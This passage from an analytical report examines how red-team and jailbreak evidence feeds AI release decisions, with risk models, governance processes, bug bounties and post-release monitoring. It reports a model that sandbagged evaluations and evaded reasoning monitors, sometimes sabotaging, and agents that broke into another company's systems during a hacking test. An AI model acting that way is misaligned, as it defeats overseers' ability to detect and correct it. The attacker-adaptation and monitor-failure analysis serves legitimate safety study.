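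Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers ask a safeguarded model the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unsafeguarded one. Real attackers would adapt. They could look up in other sources whatever the classifier blocks most reliably, and use jailbreaks only for what they can't find there. Evasion would then take less effort than E(r), and the safeguards would be less useful than calculated.

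A related assumption is that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more. Clymer and colleagues set this number at an upper bound, which is cautious in their test of repairs but can understate risk in the equation for p_post. Suppose each answer takes two hours of jailbreaking. Over 14 days of work, an attacker who wants three answers a day needs 84 hours of jailbreaking, while one who wants ten a day needs 280. If the developer assumes ten when three would be enough, its safeguards look more than three times as burdensome as they are. This matters much less with a universal jailbreak, since extra answers then take almost no effort.

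The remaining assumptions are that attempts are independent and that none succeeds in under two weeks. If attackers tend to succeed or fail together, the expected number of successes stays the same, but the successes are concentrated in a few years. Sharing a jailbreak does raise the expected number, because it changes every attacker's success curve. The two-week minimum is reasonable for a laboratory project, but it excludes fast cyberattacks.

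### When a jailbreak suddenly spreads

The equations describe a steady state, which one shared jailbreak could end. To estimate how long a developer would have to react, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment day by day in their worked example. Novices begin attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak becomes public and the safeguards stop having any effect. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the faster pace that the unsafeguarded model allows. The researchers average many such runs and plot the annualized risk.

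In the example, the risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, because attackers need time to turn better answers into a finished attack. The hypothetical developer's one-month deadline for correcting a deployment is therefore short enough, even if nobody can repair the safeguards and the developer has to restrict access instead.

The three months depend on the values that Clymer and colleagues chose, and other values can give a much shorter time. Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and the attackers are the invented ones above, who face a six-week search. If each success is counted at the end of the attempt, the uplift passes 0.03 after three or four days, because the 70 short attempts a year benefit at once and the developer started just below its limit. After four weeks it is 0.052, so a one-month response would be much too slow. A developer that wants a month to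 react has to start well below its limit or show that attackers can't make quick use of new help.

The month also starts only when the developer notices the problem. If a jailbreak circulates on a private forum for two months before anyone reports it, all three months will have passed by the time the developer acts.

Clymer and colleagues assume the worst case, that a jailbroken model is as helpful as an unsafeguarded one. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, novices with a jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet, so that jailbreak would have raised the risk much less than the simulation suggests. Clymer and colleagues also assume that a jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, which is less cautious, since news of a working jailbreak might prompt several people to start in the same week. The paper's pseudo-code also appears to count the progress made before the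 jailbreak twice. If the plotted simulation has the same error, it overstates the risk, and the correct delay would be longer than three months.

### What forecasters expect

Another way to estimate how much safeguards reduce risk is to ask knowledgeable people for the final probability rather than for each input. The largest study of this kind, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

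The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the experts' median answers.

| Condition | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
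| The same, with safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

The median expert therefore expected these measures to remove about 90% of the increase in risk from AI that enables half of non-experts. In the uplift model, counting only 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the expected toll from AI falls from about 950 deaths a year to about 100.

This can't all be credited to safeguards on AI models, because the experts were considering a package in which companies also kept their models' weights private and governments required firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Screening would obstruct an attacker even after a successful jailbreak. The result supports using both kinds of measure, but it doesn't show how much a developer's classifiers would achieve alone, or whether a jailbreak should take 30 hours or 300.

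The participants also misjudged how soon AI would reach the abilities they were asked about. Most didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. This error was about AI progress, and biologists may be better at judging how hard an attack is. Still, an expert who stood by the conditional forecasts would soon have had to abandon the 0.3% baseline.

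*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from a smaller effect on novices and uses a simple model based on historical cases and expert judgment. If AI let an additional 10% of undergraduates in science and engineering synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and produced significant results in a study of operational planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase of half a percentage point with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. That implies an average epidemic kills about two million people, so the total depends heavily on D. Specialists and forecasters who reviewed the work reached similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

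### Newer quantitative models

Cybersecurity has better data, so it is a fairer test of whether this kind of calculation can work. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success, the harm per success, and an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The exposure factor is 1 for access through a public API, below 1 for vetted access, and can be above 1 for published weights.

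They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the addition below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, public access would still add about $14 billion, so their conclusion that it would add more than $1 billion doesn't depend on the exact starting figure.

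It does depend on their other numbers, which Anterola and colleagues chose themselves for illustration. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, and the calculation ignores how AI also helps defenders against these. The $1 billion mark comes from a California law about single catastrophic incidents, while the $68 billion is an annual total of mostly small incidents. The exposure factors for different kinds of access also have no published source. Red-teaming and tests of customer vetting ought to provide these factors, but at present nobody can say whether any real system gets exposure down to 1.5%.

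Anterola and colleagues decline to give a figure for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that experts have to use their judgment to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of completing every stage and the harm from a successful attack, and nobody can check those estimates against outcomes. Anterola and colleagues say a numerical threshold would require, among other things, estimates of how much AI helps at each physical bottleneck, and they conclude that those estimates don't yet exist.

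*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and finds no consensus on best practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it. Nuclear engineers have calculated the risk of reactor accidents since the 1970s by tracing how component failures combine. They could list most of those failures in advance, but no comparable list exists for a general-purpose AI model.

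Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals. One builds scenarios and estimates the likelihood and harm of each. The other sets thresholds using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Such a network can represent how later steps in an attack depend on earlier ones, and a developer can update it with new red-team results. But it requires many probability estimates. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 32, and experts find it hard to give even a few that are well calibrated.

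### The case against a number

Anthropic rejected a numerical standard when it defended its first release under stronger safeguards in May 2025. It wrote that the risk of AI helping someone to build and use a weapon capable of catastrophic harm "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics", and that confident statements about expected damage weren't feasible either. It relied instead on its qualitative standard, which requires significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm.

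The lack of statistics is a strong objection to the absolute figures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that any estimate for rare and novel catastrophes involves debatable assumptions or great uncertainty. A precise-looking 0.0270 may also persuade readers more than it should. Clymer and colleagues call their equations a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn against relying on a result that is sensitive to the details.

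According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most developers use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, without stating how likely or how severe the harm would be. But to decide that a threshold is low enough, a developer still needs some view of how many people would misuse the model and how often they would succeed. Outsiders can't dispute that view if the developer doesn't state it.

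Anthropic expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. If attackers in the worked example could use the model freely on those days, and the safeguards blocked all help on the others, the uplift would be 10% to 20% of 0.0702, or 0.007 to 0.014. This is less than half the limit of 0.03. The uplift would reach the limit only if jailbreaks were available on about 43% of days.

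That calculation supports Anthropic's position, but it assumes that attackers gain only one day's help from each day of access. An attacker who saved up a week of questions and asked them all on a day when a jailbreak worked would lose much less from the gaps in access. If one day of access gave five days' help, jailbreaks that were available one day in ten would produce an uplift of about 0.035, which is over the developer's limit. Anthropic's case therefore depends as much on its view that attackers need continuing advice as on its estimate of how often jailbreaks will be available.

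The equations are most useful for this kind of check. They show which assumption separates an acceptable result from an unacceptable one, so that researchers can test that assumption, but they can't establish whether the true uplift is 0.007 or 0.035. A trial could give novices a jailbroken model on one day in ten and compare their plans with those of people who have it every day. Anthropic's estimate of availability can also be checked after release. The company said it would very likely notice if jailbreaks were available far more often than it expected, and could then consider costly remedies, but it didn't say how often would be too often.

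## How results decide a release

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a few senior people decide whether the evidence is good enough to justify releasing a model. Staff specialists write up the test results and the argument for release, and colleagues look for weaknesses in both. None of the three companies' policies lets an outside evaluator veto a release.

### Who writes, reviews and signs

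In 2025, Anthropic's staff wrote Capability Reports to argue that a model was safely below a capability threshold, and Safeguards Reports to argue that the protections were strong enough for a model above one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision on both. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They also had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

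OpenAI also uses two reports. For each route to harm, its staff choose safeguards, decide how to measure how well each one works, and set the result it must reach. The Safeguards Report gives the results, the remaining risk and any notable limits of the evidence. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

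OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model leaves sealed research environments for use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear which decisions the group sees.

At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body has to find the safety case adequate before general release. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework gave examples of such bodies, all internal, including the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

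### When the evidence falls short

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that its safeguards met the standard. The two executives could first approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers, switching to a less capable model for one subject, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If those measures weren't enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was the security of the weights, it had to delete them. It also had to pause the training of equally capable models until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher measures.

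Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company may continue to develop a model with High capability, but can't release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet decided what those safeguards should be when it wrote the framework, so it promised to halt further development of any model with Critical capability until it had decided.

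"Sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, and the advisory group must also consider how much risk other companies' models already create. Reasonable people could therefore read the same red-team report and disagree about whether the model may be released.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic replaced the two reports with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. In it, Anthropic must assess the risk each threat still poses after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed.

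The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still sign. The board and the trust usually receive the report afterward, and must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with other developers.

Anthropic's policy now requires external review of some reports. A review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version also leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. Since April 2026 the trust can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic may redact their copy of the report only for legal reasons.

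External reviewers' comments may come too late to affect a release. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. If both take the full time, a reviewer could publish a serious objection 37 days after the board received the report, and customers might have been using the model for months by then. Anthropic says it will try to complete external reviews before the board's own review.

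Late reviews can still be useful. According to Mowshowitz's October 2026 commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Without the review, readers would have had to trust both the report's methods and its conclusion.

The most controversial change was the end of the unconditional pledge to pause. Anthropic now commits to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a model that can automate AI research:

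- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

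Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. They also don't cover a model that could help novices make known weapons but can't automate research. If a red team easily broke the safeguards on such a model, Anthropic would have to report the risk candidly, but the policy wouldn't require it to delay.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it has since done so. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company had activated part of the policy before its stock-market listing. Later that month, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier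 models and delayed the first stage of training its next one by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose criticisms Mowshowitz discusses, thinks Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments in the rewrite. Anthropic can reply that a pledge it would be unlikely to keep in a race has little value, and that candid reports are more useful. That is a fair reply, but replacing the old pledge with a promise to consider pausing took away outsiders' clear way to tell whether the company had broken its word.

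### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat an inconclusive capability test like a failed one. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get stricter safeguards for this reason. Anthropic released it in May 2025, on the same day as the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which had the ordinary safeguards.

The rule reverses the usual burden of proof, so a company adds safeguards unless someone proves that the model isn't dangerous. Weak tests then favor caution, whereas they would favor release if the company waited for proof of danger. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would cost 200 times as much as adding safeguards, and that the safeguards would work. Adding them is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.5%. Small trials can rarely bring the chance that low, since even if all ten novices in a trial fail,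 the true success rate could be as high as 26%.

This is one reason "cannot rule out" has become such a common trigger. Another is that models now pass many of the tests whose results used to show that they lacked an ability, while laboratory trials take longer than a company usually has before a release. Precautions also get easier with practice, because a company can adapt the classifiers it built for one model to the next.

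Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to risks other than weapons. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". For this reason, it had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

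When a company says it can't rule out a danger, readers can't tell whether it thinks the probability is 2% or 60%. The rule also still leaves the developer with a hard judgment. Once a developer has assumed that its model is dangerous, it must decide from the evidence whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

Anthropic has also not applied the rule consistently at higher levels. In 2025, a model released with the stricter safeguards had to be "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Anthropic found it hard to decide whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, so the model would probably have failed a test with that wording. Under the current policy, all that matters is whether Anthropic believes a model has crossed the threshold, so the burden of proof is lighter for the more dangerous ability.

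### The available outcomes

A decision is rarely a simple yes or no. The main outcomes differ in what the evidence has to show.

| Outcome | What the evidence has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General release with ordinary safeguards | The model is below the threshold even without safeguards | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 |
| General release with stronger safeguards | Attackers are unlikely to get past them reliably | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
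| A safeguarded public version and a less restricted one for vetted users | The public version resists attack, and vetting and monitoring control the other | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Delay | The safeguards or the evidence could soon be good enough | Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, August 2026 |
| No release for now | The model does not yet meet the company's standards | GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was holding back in November 2026 |

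Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request in Claude's apps, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic's 2025 policy had listed switching to a less capable model as an interim measure for a company that had missed its safeguards standard, but in Fable 5 the switch became a normal part of the product.

Splitting a model in this way requires two safety arguments. For Fable 5, red-teaming has to show that the public can't easily reach the full abilities of Mythos 5. For Mythos 5, jailbreaks matter less because users already have fewer restrictions, so Anthropic depends on vetting, secure accounts and monitoring. If 500 organizations had access and each had a 0.2% chance per year of losing a login to a criminal, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did so within a year. A company can reduce this risk by approving fewer organizations, but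 then fewer defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI couldn't rule out a danger when it began deciding on GPT-6 Astra, just as Anthropic couldn't with Opus 4. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It compared the situation to June 2025, when it had strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology.

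The announcement followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident and the early results on Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's monitoring, alignment and containment.

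On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen the flaws in ExploitBench during training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it found and combined unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

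In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Its evidence was mostly a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. These figures don't include the further protection from classifiers and account monitoring. But a large improvement over an older model doesn't show that the remaining risk is low, especially when the new model can do much more damage.

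It is also awkward that OpenAI reached its conclusion while a new wave of red-teaming was still under way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had carried out new rounds of automated red-teaming by the release on September 3, but it gives no results for them.

OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards, and it had expected to update its framework before it had such a model. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back larger training runs for future versions until August 28. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new framework was coming, but as of December none appears to be public. Readers therefore first saw OpenAI's requirements for a Critical model in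 the same post that announced that Astra met them. OpenAI may have set the requirements internally much earlier, but outsiders can't check this.

OpenAI chose a restricted release. Ordinary customers received a version that refuses much advanced hacking work, and it refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses in their own systems (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

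OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. It found that this safeguard was weaker for Astra than for Sol, because Astra was better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. When testers told it to avoid detection, Astra could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI still released Astra because it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. That may be a reasonable trade, but OpenAI now relies more on Astra behaving well and less on monitoring.

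### Why published weights change the decision

OpenAI lists three arguments that safeguards can stop malicious users: the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these arguments holds once a company publishes a model's weights. A user can train the refusals away, run the model on a private computer where nobody monitors it, and pass a copy to anyone. So the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold without safeguards.

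A red-team exercise for an open-weight release tests the model and not its filters. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. According to the model card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the High capability level in either field. Fine-tuning is a much better test than prompting because it is the most obvious thing an attacker would do with the weights.

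The margin below the threshold also has to be larger when a model's weights are released. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower limit on what people may eventually get out of a model, because techniques improve. A model just below the threshold at release may be above it two years later, even if its weights haven't changed. A company can respond to a new technique by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model if it offers the model only through its own service, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

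Companies continue to publish model weights. On November 19, 2026, for example, Techkoll reported that the Chinese company Tencent had released the weights of its Hy4 flash model for people to run on their own computers. These releases can also affect decisions about closed models. If an open model reached the High level, OpenAI's framework would let the company relax its own safeguards under certain conditions, and Anthropic could argue that its models added little to the existing risk. One developer's poor test could therefore lower the standard for others.

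### Developers who grade their own tests

The people who approve a release work for a company that earns money from it. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so holding back a model can now affect its share price. OpenAI also has the problem of judging its own work. The Dukakis Institute, which proposes a public registry of models that have crossed capability thresholds, acknowledges that OpenAI disclosed Astra's abilities unusually well. But it objects that OpenAI defined the "Critical" threshold and that only OpenAI assessed whether Astra met it, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold matches another developer's.

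A company can also change the standard before it has to meet it. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its new security standard. Its reasons may well have been right, but when a company changes a standard so close to a release, good reasons alone won't convince others that it met the standard.

Anthropic gives the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously, and it doesn't let non-disparagement agreements prevent staff from raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. In its own 2024 review, Anthropic found several minor breaches, including a set of evaluations it finished three days late, and judged that they all posed minimal risk.

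The conflict of interest doesn't determine every decision. Anthropic paused general releases in the month of its listing, and OpenAI says that suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt it competitively. These decisions are good evidence that the companies will sometimes act against their commercial interests, but weak evidence about what they would do if a rival were about to overtake them.

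### Checks from outside

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, but the companies take part voluntarily. OpenAI promises independent tests of its safeguards only if it decides that a release warrants them and a good tester is available. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

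The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turn parts of what had been voluntary practice into legal duties. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for these laws.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. This also applies to models with published weights. Providers don't need a license before release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The regulator can therefore overrule a company's decision to release a model, although probably only after customers have it.

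SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outsiders were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. The law sets no limit on the number of jailbreaks and doesn't require an outside audit. The RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027, has similar transparency rules and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

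A duty to follow a published framework binds a company only to what the framework requires. Anthropic deals with the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't necessarily breaking the law. Calvin says that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

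Both companies now say they want common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Mowshowitz, responding in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption, in which a national law would override state laws. Mowshowitz had criticized an earlier draft bill from Anthropic because it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

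InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal that would make companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would have to do this before the model exists, not only before its release. OpenAI suggests basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The values OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

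## Keeping the finding true after release

A red-team result describes one version of a product and the attacks known at the time of testing. After release, far more people attack the product, and some of them share what they learn. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Claude Fable 5. If one in 100,000 of 200 million users spends an hour in the first week trying to break the safeguards, that adds up to 2,000 hours, about twice the effort in the public bounty before launch.

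The product also changes as the developer retrains its classifiers, adds new ways to reach the model, or loosens its filters because customers complain. Each change produces a system that the original red team never attacked.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect breaches. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary for security professionals. The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how long it takes to find or how much its answer helps. A developer can therefore accept the proof and still defend a release, provided the developer finds and closes breaches before anyone can use them for a long project.

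### What Anthropic planned to watch

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic listed the assumptions behind its argument for release and how it would check them afterward.

| Assumption | What Anthropic planned to check |
|---|---|
| Attackers need weeks of help | New evidence about how long they need access, how many there are and how complex the work is |
| The safeguards protect every product | Regular tests for differences between products |
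| Effective universal jailbreaks are rarely public | Bounty reports and searches by outside intelligence firms |
| Exempt customers keep their credentials safe | Reports of leaked keys |
| The classifiers cover the right subjects | Advice from specialists and patterns of use |
| The bounty pays enough | Prices on black markets and the number of active red-teamers |

If a change could materially weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The officer also had to go through the list before Anthropic released a substantially different model, put an existing one into a new kind of product, or offered a new form of access such as fine-tuning.

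The policy then in force required Anthropic to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. Most items on the resulting list name something to monitor but set no threshold for action. The closest to a threshold is Anthropic's expectation that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year.

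That expectation depends on how quickly Anthropic notices and fixes public jailbreaks, as well as how rare they are. If Anthropic takes five days to notice a jailbreak and ten more to fix it, attackers can use each one for 15 days, and between two and five a year would use up the allowance. If noticing and fixing take one day each, the allowance covers 18 to 36 jailbreaks a year.

### Paying for reports

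Anthropic has raised its top reward several times. It offered up to $15,000 in its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in 2024 and up to $25,000 for the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The continuing program it described in May 2025 paid $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated March 16, sets the maximum at $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak.

The current program covers only biological threats. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful questions and free access to a copy of its latest, most advanced model with the classifiers in use at the time. Participants can report a jailbreak at any time, so the test continues as the product changes. Anthropic decides how much each report is worth, using its own rubric for detail and accuracy.

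It is hard to say whether $35,000 is enough. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 that cost less than an estimated $14,000. A red-teamer who had to spend that much on an attempt would need at least a 40% chance of winning the full prize to break even. The free access may lower the cost, but a criminal buyer might offer more than Anthropic does. In 2025 Anthropic said it might raise the rewards if it found that jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere.

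Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars them from describing a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This keeps working methods away from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the jailbreaks or checking how long each one took to fix. Anthropic could publish the number of jailbreaks and the time each took to fix without revealing any method.

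A bounty can also test the monitoring. Normally a company doesn't know how many attacks its monitors have missed, but it knows which bounty participants succeeded. If 20 participants get past the classifiers and the monitors flag 18 of them, the monitors have caught 90%. They would probably catch a smaller share of criminals, who have more reason to hide than someone who is paid for a jailbreak.

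### Looking for attacks that got through

A real-time classifier has to return a result before the user notices a delay. Offline monitoring examines conversations afterward, so it can use larger and more accurate classifiers. Anthropic uses it here mainly to find jailbreaks that have already worked and to measure how often people discover new ones.

Successful attacks are rare, so even accurate monitors can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose monitors read 10 million conversations that the real-time classifiers allowed, 20 of which contain a working jailbreak. If the monitors catch 90% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 10,000, investigators receive 18 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms. They then need other clues, such as an account that asks related questions for several weeks, to decide which cases to examine first.

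Monitoring also requires stored conversations. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, which it said hurt its relations with customers but let it study and respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 announcement of the next version, describes a replacement for business customers. The data will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer's staff will do any human review by default. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use both models with no data retention.

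Anthropic presumably has no past conversations from those customers to search when somebody reports a new jailbreak. The real-time classifiers still run, and an established business is less likely than an anonymous user to want a weapon. But someone using credentials stolen from one of these businesses would leave less evidence.

Anthropic also pays intelligence firms to search public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks. Prices can be informative even if nobody learns the method, since a model whose jailbreaks sell for ten times as much as another's is probably harder to break. A high price also gives sellers a reason not to claim the bounty. The searches are most likely to find methods that many people know, and least likely to find one that a seller offers privately to a few trusted buyers.

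### Retraining the classifiers

Once Anthropic has a report of an attack, it can use a language model to write many variations of the attack and retrain a classifier on them. In Anthropic's 2025 test on recorded attacks, this cut the later attacks' success rate from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create the new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, though putting it into the product could take days. It expected to finish many repairs within 1 to 10 days. Repairing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months, because Anthropic might have to design a new kind of defense.

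The repair raised the false alarm rate on biology questions in GPQA, the difficult science exam, from 17.9% to 21.5%. If five repairs each added the same amount, the classifier would block about 36% of these questions, twice as many as at the start. Anthropic thought it could probably limit the increase by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

These figures are from 2025, and Anthropic does not appear to have published newer ones. Its more recent accounts describe individual fixes, especially the one it made after the US government intervened against Fable 5.

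### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly shared the findings with Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed them with US officials, as part of broader concerns about frontier models rather than Anthropic in particular. Anthropic already had a poor relationship with parts of the government. The Pentagon had named it a supply-chain risk, and senior officials had clashed with its leaders over regulation, surveillance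 and autonomous weapons.

On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

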